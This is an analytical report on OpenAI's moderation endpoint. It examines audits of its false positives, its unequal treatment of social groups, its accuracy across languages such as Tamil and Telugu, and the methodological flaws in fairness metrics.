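Nearly half of the comments expressed bias against a group, although they were labelled harmless in the datasets. Some of these may have been flagged correctly, even though the study counted them as errors. Others look like clear mistakes, such as flagging a comment that criticised the Catholic Church for locking its doors.

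Only 1 of the 50 plots and test texts for OpenAI's model had none of the themes, compared with 34 of 50 for Llama Guard. OpenAI's model usually reacted to a recognisable theme, even when the text was harmless. Examples include a synopsis about a girl who accuses her stepfather of rape and a message from OpenAI's own test set urging someone with a self-harm injury to see a doctor.

### Is a flag on a PG-13 plot a mistake?

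Proebsting and colleagues count every flag on the synopsis of a PG-13 film as an error. They argue that a synopsis is usually milder than the film, so if the film is suitable for teenagers, the synopsis should be too. They acknowledge that companies may set stricter standards, but want to measure how far those standards depart from widely accepted ones.

A violence flag may still be correct under OpenAI's definition, which covers depictions and makes no exception for fiction. A summary of a murder mystery depicts a death whatever the film's rating, which indicates only whether the film is suitable for people of a certain age.

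Blocking the summary could still be a mistake. A screenwriting tool that rejected every murder would be useless for crime drama, though the operator of a story generator for small children might want to reject them all. The false positive rates for film plots are therefore a reasonable estimate of how much acceptable fiction a developer would lose by blocking every flagged text, but a poor estimate of how often the model misapplies OpenAI's rules.

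The same problem affects the comparison between groups. If films about one religion are more often about war, the endpoint could flag them more often even while applying the same rule to every film. Proebsting and colleagues accept that their film data can't show whether the mention of a group caused a flag. The effect on writers would be unequal either way, but retraining the model to ignore the names of groups would not help if battle scenes caused the flags.

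Flags in other categories are harder to justify under OpenAI's definitions. The self-harm category includes depictions, so it might cover a person's description of old scars. But a sexual flag on a synopsis about a rape accusation would be wrong, because the synopsis is not meant to arouse. A hate flag on a neutral comment about Islam is the clearest error, because OpenAI's original labelling rules allowed neutral statements about a group.

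## Does it treat social groups unequally, and why do audits disagree?

Two audits from 2025 disagree about how fairly the endpoint treats social groups. Hartmann and colleagues concluded that it seemed the least biased of five commercial services. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, found it the least fair of four. Both audits also tested Perspective and Google's moderation service, and Achara and Chhabra found Google's the fairest.

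The audits disagree mainly because they measured different things. Hartmann and colleagues changed the name of the group in a sentence and checked whether the score changed, while Achara and Chhabra counted how often each service flagged real comments about different groups. A change of model probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Achara and Chhabra tested text-moderation-007, and Hartmann and colleagues also tested a text-only model, possibly the same one.

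The results suggest that the text-only models treated some groups unequally, most clearly in texts about sexual orientation. Neither ranking reliably shows which service is fairest.

### Changing only the name of the group

The measure that Hartmann and colleagues used is called counterfactual token fairness:

fairness score = hate score with the majority group's name − hate score with the minority group's name.

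For example, the five services gave "Being Christian is fun" an average score of 0.36 and "Being Muslim is fun" 0.42, so the fairness score is −0.06. A negative score means the services rated the sentence as more hateful when it named the minority group. The score is positive for the pair "Being White is fun" (0.33) and "Being Asian is fun" (0.21).

The team used 34 pairs of words, such as "gay" and "straight", in two kinds of text:

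| Source | Sentence pairs | Average length | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short templates, such as "Being gay is great" | 25,738 | 5 words | 50% |
| HateXplain posts | 9,190 | 20 words | 85% |

Every service gave higher hate scores to sentences about LGBTQIA+ people than to the same sentences about straight people, and this was the strongest bias in the audit. The average fairness score for the word "gay" was −0.24, compared with −0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label, though the paper doesn't attribute these figures to a particular service. Sentences about Latino people usually scored slightly lower than the same sentences about white people. Amazon's service had the strongest bias overall, against Muslims and Jews, but only in harmless text. OpenAI's model had the smallest differences across groups and datasets.

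This test has a big advantage over counting flags. Only the group mentioned in the sentence changes, so the result can't be affected by any tendency to discuss one group more angrily than another. The test also doesn't depend on anyone having labelled the sentences correctly.

Some of the swaps change more than which group a post mentions, though. The team replaced "trans" with "straight" and "arabic" with "christian", pairs that aren't true opposites. In one HateXplain post, a complaint about Muslim immigration and the Muslim world cheating Christians became one about the Christian world cheating Christians. A classifier could reasonably score the two versions differently.

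Some groups also had very little data. The templates didn't cover disability, and HateXplain supplied only 31 pairs for it. HateXplain had 4,140 pairs about Muslims, but 97% were toxic, leaving only about 120 harmless ones. Bias shows up most clearly in harmless text, because a hateful sentence scores close to the maximum whichever group it names.

Comparing the services is harder still because they score on different scales. Suppose one service scores the two versions of a harmless sentence 0.001 and 0.004, while another scores them 0.1 and 0.4. The score quadruples in both cases, but the difference is 0.003 for the first and 0.3 for the second. If OpenAI's older model, whose scores weren't calibrated, scored most harmless sentences close to zero, it would have looked fair on this measure almost automatically. It may also have had an advantage on the templates, since OpenAI had trained its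 original model on similar ones.

### The same audit gives a second answer

Hartmann and colleagues also measured how well each service separated hateful from harmless texts about each group. They used a version of ROC AUC calculated on a mixture, half of it texts about the group and half random texts from the same dataset. This table shows each service's results for its worst and best group:

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
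|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 72–87% | 84–95% | 82–93% |
| Perspective | 86–98% | 76–90% | 72–90% |
| Amazon | 85–96% | 70–90% | 68–86% |
| Microsoft | 58–73% | 72–81% | 49–71% |
| Google | 45–73% | 31–83% | 41–76% |

OpenAI's results were the most even across groups on ToxiGen, but Amazon's and Perspective's were better and more even on Civil Comments. After also considering accuracy and error rates, the team judged Amazon and Perspective the most balanced across groups, so its "least biased" verdict on OpenAI applies only to the swapping test.

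LGBTQIA+ people were OpenAI's worst-scoring group on Civil Comments, at 72%, and its best-scoring group on HateXplain, at 95%. An audit using only one of these datasets could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from an audit using only the other. Achara and Chhabra took most of their data from Jigsaw's comments, which appear to be from the same collection as Civil Comments.

The third experiment is further evidence that OpenAI's model had some of this bias. The team hid words from texts the services had misclassified and estimated how much each word had contributed to the error. The words that contributed most to OpenAI's false alarms on ToxiGen included "gay", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". Two of the researchers then read a sample of the false alarms and attributed 15% of OpenAI's to a neutral mention of a group, compared with 27% of Microsoft's and 6% of Perspective's.

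### Counting how many comments each service flags

Achara and Chhabra used a simpler measure, the demographic parity gap:

gap = | share of comments about group A flagged − share of comments about group B flagged |.

A gap of 0 is ideal on this measure. The researchers used OpenAI's own flag. Perspective, Google and Clarifai provide only scores, so for these the researchers counted a comment as flagged if any category scored 0.5 or more.

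They chose Jigsaw comments that mentioned a single group and compared the group they treated as the majority with all the others combined. OpenAI's gaps were:

| Subject | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | Heterosexual people and all others | 13.2 points |
| Gender | Men and all others | 7.4 points |
| Ethnicity | White people and all others | 5.1 points |
| Disability | Physical and all other disabilities | 3.3 points |

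Sexual orientation had the widest gap for all four services. The disability figure is of little use for judging whether the endpoint treats disabled people fairly, because it compares one kind of disability with others. The gaps are all absolute values, so they don't show which group had more of its comments flagged.

The researchers also collected 1,147 political comments from left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit forums, and three graduate students labelled each one by political leaning. This part of the study is about who wrote a comment. The Jigsaw labels record which group a comment mentions, so they can't show whether the endpoint flags gay users more often than straight ones.

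OpenAI's gaps changed when comments mentioned two kinds of identity. Among comments about both gender and sexual orientation, the sexual orientation gap rose from 13.2 to 17.1 points and the gender gap fell from 7.4 to 5.6. Among comments that mentioned gender and either ethnicity or disability, the gender gap also fell and the other gap roughly doubled. This doesn't prove that the model is harsher on people who belong to two minority groups, because these were different comments and may have contained more or less abuse.

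### Why a service that flags almost everything can look fair

The demographic parity gap does not account for whether the flags are correct. If 30 of 100 comments about one group are toxic and 10 of 100 about another are, a perfect classifier flags exactly those comments and has a gap of 20 points. A classifier that flags every comment has a gap of zero, and one that flags at random has a gap of zero on average.

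A perfect classifier could close the gap between the groups only by making mistakes. To flag 20 comments about each group, it would have to let through 10 toxic comments about the first group and flag 10 harmless comments about the second.

For services between these extremes, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the toxic shares for the two groups, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. If the service is equally accurate for both groups, then

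gap = | *p*₁ − *p*₂ | × | *r* − *f* |.

The gap therefore shrinks as a service gets worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. The next table applies the formula to the same two groups, using the error rates that Hartmann and colleagues measured on Civil Comments:

| Classifier | Harmless comments flagged | Flagged when 30% are toxic | Flagged when 10% are toxic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
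| Perfect | 0% | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 26.0% | 10.9% | 15.2 points |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 34.3% | 22.8% | 11.5 points |
| Google | 58.4% | 70.3% | 62.4% | 8.0 points |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Google's service has the smallest gap of the three because it flags so many harmless comments. This could explain why it ranked as the fairest in one audit but had the highest false positive rate on all four datasets in the other. This explanation is an inference from the two audits' results, and neither paper tested it.

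Some details in Achara and Chhabra's paper support it. Google's gaps were close to those of a baseline that flagged comments at random, and an appendix shows that Google flagged a much larger share of comments than the other services did. When Achara and Chhabra raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, which makes a service flag less, Google's fairness results got worse. They also point out that some of Google's 16 labels are unrelated to safety, which may have added to its flags here, as in the other audit.

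However, the formula doesn't explain OpenAI's result. If differences in toxicity alone caused the gaps, Perspective should have had wider gaps than OpenAI. Achara and Chhabra found wider gaps for OpenAI, which suggests that its model was more accurate for some groups than for others.

The endpoint's poor ROC AUC for LGBTQIA+ people on Civil Comments is consistent with this, as are the extra false alarms that Proebsting and colleagues found on harmless comments about LGBT people. OpenAI's flag also covers sexual content, which none of the six Perspective scores in the audit covers. Comments about sexual orientation may mention sex more often, which could have widened OpenAI's gap.

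Achara and Chhabra tried to make the comparison fairer with a second measure, conditional statistical parity, which calculates the same gap using only comments that another model had classified as negative towards the group they mention. OpenAI had the widest gaps on this measure too. But about two thirds of the comments counted as negative, and a negative comment isn't necessarily toxic. If the negative comments about one group are more often abusive, an accurate classifier will still have a gap.

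For a better check, researchers could use the Jigsaw comments' existing toxicity labels to calculate the share of harmless comments flagged and the share of toxic comments missed for each group. This would show whether the 13-point gap comes from differences in the comments or from the model's mistakes.

The demographic parity gap is still useful to someone who runs a website. If a filter removes 30% of the comments about one group and 10% of those about another, discussion of the first group shrinks more, whatever the reason. The gap also doesn't rely on toxicity labels, which can reflect the annotators' biases. A gap is a good reason to look more closely at a service, but on its own is weak evidence that the service is unfair.

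### Do all groups get the same protection?

A filter can also be unfair by letting through more attacks on some groups than on others. Fasching and Lelkes tested this on omni-moderation, the current model, so their results are more relevant today than those of the two audits above. Their full set has more than 1.3 million template sentences. Every group appears in the same 7,668 hostile ones, so the wording of the attacks can't explain any difference in scores between groups.

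These are the average scores that six of the seven systems gave to attacks on two of the groups:

| System | Christians | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
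| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |

Omni-moderation gave attacks on Christians the second-highest score in the table and attacks on "woke people" the lowest. The gap between the two groups was far larger than for any other system here.

OpenAI's rules explain at least part of this. Religion is one of the protected traits in OpenAI's definition of hate, but political views aren't, so an insult to "woke people" should count as harassment instead. The paper doesn't explain how it combined OpenAI's separate hate and harassment scores into one number. A low result for "woke people" follows from the rules if the paper used only the hate score, but is harder to defend if it also used the harassment score, because harassment covers abuse of any target.

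Average scores across the seven systems followed a similar pattern. They were 0.822 for attacks based on sexual orientation, 0.786 for race, and 0.557 for education. Attacks on groups that hate speech rules often leave out scored lowest.

### Is a wide spread of scores a sign of inconsistency?

Omni-moderation's scores for the hostile sentences had the widest spread of the seven systems. Its interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, was 0.747, compared with 0.444 for DeepSeek V3, the next widest, and 0.014 for Mistral's moderation service. Fasching and Lelkes interpret the wide spread as a sign of less consistent decisions.

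But the sentences vary widely in severity, from accusing a group of being too sensitive to saying that it needs to be exterminated. A perfectly consistent model that scored the mildest 40% of sentences at 0.1 and the rest at 0.95 would have an interquartile range of 0.85, even wider than omni-moderation's. A model that gave every sentence the same score would have a range of zero, despite failing to distinguish mild sentences from severe ones.

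Mistral's narrow range seems to come partly from this kind of insensitivity. Its service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan and white nationalists, while omni-moderation gave the same sentences average scores of 0.03 and 0.02, respectively. Fasching and Lelkes concluded that OpenAI's model relies more on what a sentence says about a group, while Mistral's model and Perspective rely more on which group it names.

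OpenAI's approach avoids false alarms on friendly sentences, but omni-moderation probably wouldn't flag a chatbot for calling Klan members great people, even though a company may not want it to say that. It also gave average scores of only 0.018 to 0.142 to positive sentences that used slurs for Black people, while Claude gave them at least 0.855. Whether those sentences are hateful may depend on who is speaking, which the test sentences don't specify.

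The overall spread therefore can't show whether omni-moderation is inconsistent, but a breakdown of the data could. Because every group appears with every insult, researchers could split the variation in scores into a part due to the insult, a part due to the group and an unexplained remainder. A good classifier should score an insult and a death threat differently, so large differences when only the religion named in a sentence changes would be much better evidence of unequal treatment.

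The evidence of inconsistency is more direct for the older model, text-moderation-007. Achara and Chhabra had GPT-3.5 reword comments and sent them to the model again. Of the Reddit comments it had originally flagged, it flagged only 35% after the rewording. The rewording often made comments politer, for example by changing "crap" to "low-quality products". But when the researchers checked 100 harmful Reddit comments by hand, only 16 had become harmless. The model seems to have reacted strongly to rude words, and omni-moderation may do the same, though this test didn't include it.

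### One threshold for every group

Omni-moderation's apparent threshold for calling a sentence hateful was the same, about 0.40, whichever group the sentence named. The thresholds of general-purpose language models varied more by group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, for instance, was lower for some groups than for others.

But a shared threshold doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If a model scores the same insult 0.6 for one group and 0.3 for another, a threshold of 0.40 flags only the first. Fasching and Lelkes suggest that the bias may have moved "upstream" into the scores. A developer who checks only that the threshold is shared would miss this bias.

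The scores don't show which system is right, because the researchers had no human ratings to compare them with. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers are now comparing the results with people's judgments.

### An early test of political bias

The argument about unequal protection began soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Danger in the Machine* (2023), Rozado tested the January 2023 version of the endpoint, which used an early text-only model. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, published the report. The results concern the moderation system, not the chatbot's own opinions, although Duggan (2023), in an earlier news story about the research, described the prompts as going to ChatGPT.

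Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates, which made 6,764 sentences for each group. He then compared the average hate scores. Disabled people came first of 78 group names and wealthy people last. Some of the other positions were:

| Groups | Positions out of 78 |
|---|---|
| Blacks and whites | 2 and 25 |
| Muslims and Christians | 10 and 37 |
| Women and men | 21 and 51 |
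| Liberals and conservatives | 58 and 66 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 72 and 77 |

Rozado concluded that the system usually gave more protection to groups that left-leaning people see as disadvantaged. But he also noted that it wasn't especially protective of elderly, poor or less educated people, and that it favoured liberals and Democrats even though people don't generally see them as disadvantaged.

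Whether a sentence named women or men accounted for 7.8% of the variation in scores, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The four labels for Democrats, Republicans and their voters accounted for only 2.4%. Most of the variation therefore came from the adjectives and templates. These figures describe differences in average scores, so they don't show how many more sentences about one group the endpoint would have flagged.

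The main objection is that Rozado tested only the hate category, which OpenAI defines partly by protected status. Wealth, education and party membership aren't on OpenAI's current list of protected traits, so insults to wealthy people or Republicans should get low hate scores. The definition was vaguer when Rozado ran his test. Markov and colleagues defined hate as abuse of "specific chosen groups" because of their identity, without listing the groups. But the endpoint had launched without a harassment category, so it may still have had no suitable category for insults to Republicans.

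This objection explains why political and economic groups are near the bottom, but not the gaps between women and men or between Muslims and Christians. Gender and religion are protected traits, and the definition doesn't protect women more than men. The objection also doesn't explain the gap between liberals and conservatives, since the definition protects neither group.

The names may account for some of the differences. "Blacks" came 2nd but "African Americans" came 19th, although the two names largely refer to the same people. "Non-disabled" people came 23rd, ahead of whites, perhaps because the model reacted to the word "disabled". OpenAI's training templates, which were very similar to Rozado's sentences, may also have contributed. If the templates named more minorities than majorities and few political groups, the model could have learned a ranking like the one he found. OpenAI hasn't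 published the list of groups, so this is only a possibility.

Rozado tested a model that OpenAI has since replaced at least twice, so those results can't show whether omni-moderation has a political bias. Fasching and Lelkes's sentences name liberals, conservatives, Democrats and Republicans, so their data could be used to find out. A fair test would need to include the harassment score as well as the hate score.

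## How well does it work outside English?

Omni-moderation's accuracy outside English varies greatly by language. In outside tests, it caught nearly all the toxic texts in a Portuguese dataset, about a third of those in a Thai dataset, and about 4% of harmful Tamil texts. OpenAI reports large gains over the previous model, but outside researchers don't appear to have published a test of both models on the same non-English texts.

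### Why accuracy falls

Only about 5% of the labelled examples used to train the original endpoint were in languages other than English. If a Tamil slur never appears in those examples, the model has to recognise it from whatever it learned about Tamil in its earlier, general training.

The way a language model splits text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, can make this harder. A common English word is usually one token, but a word in a less common language may break into many fragments that mean little on their own. None of the tests described here measured how much this affects the endpoint. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) report that every model they tried as a basis for their own classifier did poorly on Tamil, and they suggest separate tokenisation methods as a possible remedy.

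Recognising some harmful texts also requires local knowledge. De Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), in *RTP-LX*, give the example of a question about a monarch's role in a country. The question sounds harmless, but in Thailand, where criticising the royal family can have legal consequences, the answer may offend some readers. Laws also differ by country, and *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of German newspaper comments, points out that the endpoint does not account for this.

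### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested omni-moderation against text-moderation-007 in 40 languages and reported an overall improvement of 42%. The new model did better in 39 of the 40 languages (98%). OpenAI measured performance by weighted AUPRC on an internal test set that it calls "hard".

The largest gains are less impressive than they sound. AUPRC can't exceed 1, so a score that rose 6.4-fold must have started at 0.16 or lower:

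| Language | Reported gain | Highest possible old score |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 6.4 times | 0.16 |
| Bengali | 5.6 times | 0.18 |
| Marathi | 4.6 times | 0.22 |
| Low-resource languages such as Khmer and Swati | 70% | 0.59 |

A 6.4-fold gain in Telugu could mean a rise from 0.15 to 0.96, which would make the model excellent in that language, or from 0.05 to 0.32, which would leave it weak. The old model may have been little better than guessing in Telugu, but checking this requires the share of texts that were harmful, which OpenAI's post doesn't give.

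OpenAI also reported that omni-moderation's scores in Spanish, German, Italian, Polish, Vietnamese, Portuguese, French, Chinese and Indonesian exceed the old model's score in English. This claim is more useful because it compares every language to the same baseline. The new model may still work less well in those languages than in English, since its English score rose too.

The post doesn't explain whether people wrote the test texts in each language or translated them from English. OpenAI repeated the claim about 40 languages in its 2026 developer document but gave no figures for any of them.

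### Results for several languages together

The broadest outside test is in *PolyGuard*, by Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), a different project from the Poly-Guard benchmark described earlier. The team built a guard model for 17 languages. They didn't run the commercial services on their own 17-language test set, but they did compare them on four existing ones:

| F1 score, in percent | Omni-moderation, English | Omni-moderation, other languages | Perspective, English | Perspective, other languages |
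|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 87.5 | 74.1 | 97.1 | 82.0 |
| OpenAI's 2022 test set | 74.4 | 68.1 | 69.4 | 64.2 |
| XSafety | 58.0 | 22.5 | 27.6 | 6.6 |
| MultiJail | 82.6 | 66.9 | 53.8 | 45.4 |

Every system in the study did worse outside English on all four datasets. The result on OpenAI's dataset is the easiest to interpret because the team translated the English texts with Google Translate and kept the labels. The drop of about 6 points therefore reflects only the change of language and any translation errors.

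The much larger fall on XSafety may be due more to the test than to omni-moderation. The score of PolyGuard's own best model fell slightly further, from 72.1% to 35.3%. XSafety and MultiJail were designed to test whether chatbots produce unsafe replies, so Kumar and colleagues had to use automatic tools to label the texts for a moderation test.

Perspective's lead on RTP-LX may also partly reflect how the prompts were chosen. Most of them come from RealToxicityPrompts, whose creators had scored them with Perspective, and De Wynter and colleagues used those scores to decide which prompts to include. People then relabelled the prompts, but the selection probably favoured the kind of toxicity Perspective recognises.

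Google's moderation service beat omni-moderation outside English on three of the four datasets. As in Hartmann and colleagues' audit, it may have flagged more text, harmful or not, which raises F1 on a mostly harmful dataset such as RTP-LX.

Kumar and colleagues also tested text that mixes languages within a sentence. Omni-moderation's F1 score fell from 82.8% on English prompts to 74.2% on mixed versions. On a second set, it scored 73.3% in English, 68.1% on mixed text and 63.8% on full translations. The English words left in the mixed text may have helped the model.

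These are combined scores, so they can hide large differences between languages. An average of 74% could include a language at 90% and another at 20%.

### Results for single languages

The next table shows how much harmful text omni-moderation caught in six languages. The first three rows are from *PolyGuard*. The others are from a test by Tan and colleagues, who work mainly at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Their paper gives only accuracy and a weighted F1 score for each language, but only one set of counts fits both figures, so the share caught can be calculated. Native speakers wrote 391 cases for the test.

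| Language | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 99.8% | Not tested |
| Ukrainian | 41.6% | Not tested |
| Thai | 34.0% | Not tested |
| Chinese | 45 of 98 (46%) | 1 of 19 |
| Malay | 45 of 139 (32%) | 6 of 27 |
| Tamil | 3 of 72 (4%) | 0 of 36 |

Tan and colleagues don't name the model version, but they must have used omni-moderation, because their list of the endpoint's categories includes the two "illicit" ones.

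The model, Perspective and Google's service all caught more than 90% of the Portuguese texts, so these were probably easy to recognise. The model caught only 54.2% of the texts in an English set from the same collection, but this doesn't show that it understands Portuguese better than English. The Portuguese test included no harmless texts, so it doesn't show how many ordinary Portuguese comments the model would flag.

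The Singapore test was designed to be hard. Its writers included disguised spellings, role play and borderline cases, and labelled the texts using a local taxonomy that counts some behaviour as harmful only because society disapproves of it. The endpoint's 46% catch rate in Chinese is therefore a poor estimate of how it would do on ordinary Chinese comments. The writers also made up different cases for each language, which may explain part of the gap between Chinese and Malay.

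### The failure in Tamil

Neither of these problems is likely to explain a result as low as 3 in 72, and a second dataset supports it. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, had GPT-4o mini translate 1,341 texts from Singlish, Singapore's everyday variety of English, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Because the texts are the same in each language, the results are easier to compare:

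| Endpoint's F1 score, in percent | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory statements | 41.2 | 47.6 | 1.9 |
| Insults | 56.4 | 47.9 | 2.5 |
| Physical violence | 63.1 | 57.4 | 14.8 |
| Illegal activities | 14.2 | 10.3 | 0.6 |

*LionGuard 2* reports an overall F1 score of 7.4% for the endpoint on the Tamil translations. About 77% of the texts are harmful, so low precision can hardly explain the score. The score implies that the endpoint caught only about 4% of the harmful texts, the same share as in the cases that native speakers wrote.

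Poor translation can't be the main reason for the endpoint's poor results on the translated Tamil, since it did just as badly on original Tamil. The Tamil translations were weaker than the others, though. Human raters gave them an average of 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.83 for Chinese and 4.09 for Malay. Singlish slang and swearing are hard to translate into Tamil because Singlish borrows many words from Hokkien and Malay that have no direct Tamil equivalent.

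Other systems scored far higher on the same translations. Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's guard model, had an F1 score of 73.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had 83.3%. But a program that flagged every text would score about 87%. The native speakers' cases show the trade-off better. Judging from its published scores, Llama Guard 4 caught roughly 40 of the 72 harmful Tamil cases but wrongly flagged about 14 of the 36 harmless ones.

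The translated test was also somewhat unfair to the endpoint, because about a fifth of the original texts came from an automated search for mistakes made by five systems, including OpenAI's. This could have lowered the endpoint's score compared with newer systems that weren't part of the search. But it doesn't explain why the endpoint did so much worse in Tamil than in Chinese, since both versions contain the same texts.

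### Do these results confirm OpenAI's claim?

They neither confirm nor refute it. To measure the gain, someone would have to run both generations of the model on the same texts, and OpenAI has shut down the older one.

A researcher could still make the comparison with saved results. *Digital Guardians* tested the June 2024 version of the endpoint on reader comments from German newspaper sites. That version had 11 categories, so it was a text-only model. OpenAI reports that omni-moderation scores higher in some languages, including German, than the old model did in English. Running the new model on those comments would directly test at least part of that claim.

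Even the Tamil result is compatible with what OpenAI reported. The post doesn't state whether Tamil was among the 40 languages. OpenAI also measured how well the model ranks texts, while in their main tests Tan and colleagues counted a text as flagged only if a category score exceeded 0.5. The ranking could have improved a lot while most harmful Tamil texts still scored below 0.5.

### Translated texts and native ones

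Most multilingual tests use translations, because translating a labelled English dataset is cheaper than collecting and labelling new texts in every language. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation-based tests can add noise to the measurements and that fewer results exist for low-resource languages and dialects.

Translating a test keeps the subject matter the same, so if a classifier catches a threat in English but misses it in Thai, the language is the most likely reason. But translation can also weaken the threat, and then the classifier is marked wrong for missing something that is no longer very harmful. Tan and colleagues suspected this kind of weakening when they used GPT-4o mini to translate local comments into Malay and Tamil as training data. Adding the translations made their classifier worse, and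 a manual check suggested that the translations had lost some of the toxicity or got the context wrong.

The problem isn't universal. Kumar and colleagues translated chatbot conversations from English and asked people to judge a sample. The majority verdicts on the translations nearly always matched those on the originals. Chatbot prompts often state plainly what the user wants, so they may lose less meaning in translation than slang does.

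Translation can also make a classifier look better than it is, because even a carefully translated English test set lacks the insults that exist only in Thai or Turkish. To reduce this problem, de Wynter and colleagues had professional translators replace American references with local ones where that made sense. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington could become Toussaint Louverture. They also collected 50 to 100 new prompts for each language other than English. These had to be offensive to a native speaker, hard to translate and free of swear words.

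A simple list of toxic words flagged about 24% of the toxic prompts overall, but its rate was about 8 percentage points lower for locally written prompts than for adapted ones. A classifier that depends on obvious words would probably have the same weakness. *PolyGuard* combines the two kinds of prompts in its RTP-LX score, so it doesn't show whether omni-moderation has this weakness.

Texts by native speakers avoid the translation problem, but they make languages harder to compare. One dataset may consist of open abuse and another of sarcasm, and the annotators may have different standards. Researchers often collect texts that are more hateful than ordinary posts. *HateDay* (2024) tested Perspective and several open-source detectors on a representative sample of one day's tweets, where they did much worse than on academic datasets. Average precision, which is closely related to AUPRC, was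 23.1% for European languages and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. These figures are low partly because hate is rare in ordinary tweets.

A single score for "Chinese" can also hide regional differences. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in Taiwan, notes that researchers usually test guard models by language, although the same word can mean different things in different places. The endpoint's results on Chinese written in Singapore may therefore not be a reliable predictor of its performance in Taiwan.

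### Perspective's trouble with German

The Tamil results show a model missing harmful text. Perspective instead overestimated toxicity in German, which is much better represented online than Tamil. For *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) collected about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, compared with 0.023 in the other countries.

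To check whether people in German-speaking countries were just ruder, the team translated German and Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored them again. The median score for the German tweets fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Machine translation may have softened some of them, but the scores of the Italian tweets, which were translated the same way, barely changed. In a random sample, the German original typically scored 0.085 higher than its translation, while the Italian original scored 0.006 lower.

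These differences had a large effect on texts near the usual threshold of 0.5 to 0.7, though they look small compared with the threshold itself. On average, a site using Perspective would have moderated four times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

Nogara and colleagues couldn't find the cause. German letters such as "ä" didn't explain it, because tweets without them had nearly the same scores. A few exact scores accounted for more than 10% of the German results, which suggests a fault in the model. Some ordinary words, such as "nicht" ("not"), were linked to these scores, but the scores also appeared in tweets without those words.

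Languages other than German were also affected. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), on a Korean language model, found that Perspective gave the same content higher toxicity scores in Korean than in English. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that certain languages consistently scored as more toxic when its team translated the same English prompts into them. Yet Perspective missed nearly all the harmful content in Chua and colleagues' Tamil translations, with an F1 score of 1.0%.

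Nobody appears to have published a test of omni-moderation like Nogara and colleagues'. In the Singapore test, the model wrongly flagged 7 of 82 harmless cases, 6 of them in Malay, but 82 cases are far too few to estimate a false positive rate for any language.

### Languages without an independent test

No separate outside results appear to exist for Telugu, Bengali, Marathi, Khmer or Swati, the five languages OpenAI named for their large gains. The original version of RTP-LX includes none of them, so that combined score probably doesn't cover them either.

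Independent evidence is also thin for the nine languages in which OpenAI reports that omni-moderation does better than the old model did in English. Outside evaluations give separate results for Portuguese and Chinese, but apparently not for Spanish, German, Italian, Polish, Vietnamese, French or Indonesian. *PolyGuard* includes some of these seven languages in its combined scores, which don't show how the model does in any one of them.

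Researchers have begun to test regional forms of a language too. *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025) compares omni-moderation with a specialised model from the company Typica.ai on Darija, the Arabic spoken in Morocco. It notes that OpenAI's model hasn't been explicitly tested on Darija or adapted to it. Even if OpenAI published a good score for standard Arabic, a developer in Morocco would have little reason to assume it applied to comments in Darija.

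## Does it understand dialect, reclaimed slurs and replies to hate?

Much of the concern about dialect comes from two 2019 studies, which Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) summarise in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all five. The labels were part of the problem, because annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them its likely dialect.

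Both studies came out three years before the endpoint, so their figures don't apply to it. There is less evidence on the endpoint itself. Its text-only models wrongly flagged some posts in dialect, some reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use without hostility) and some counter-speech (replies that condemn hate, often by quoting it). The studies described here don't establish how often this happened. In tests on Singlish, missed harmful content seems to have been a bigger problem than false alarms.

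### Which words led to the errors?

In their third experiment, run in July and August 2024 when OpenAI's model was still text-only, Hartmann and colleagues hid words in misjudged ToxiGen and HateXplain texts to see which words had caused the errors. From the changes in score, they calculated each word's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Here it is the average amount that a word adds to the service's score, over every order in which the text's words could be added.

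Suppose a two-word text scores 0.7, the first word alone scores 0.5, the second alone scores 0.2, and the text scores 0.1 with both words hidden. The first word adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The second word's value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.6, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.7.

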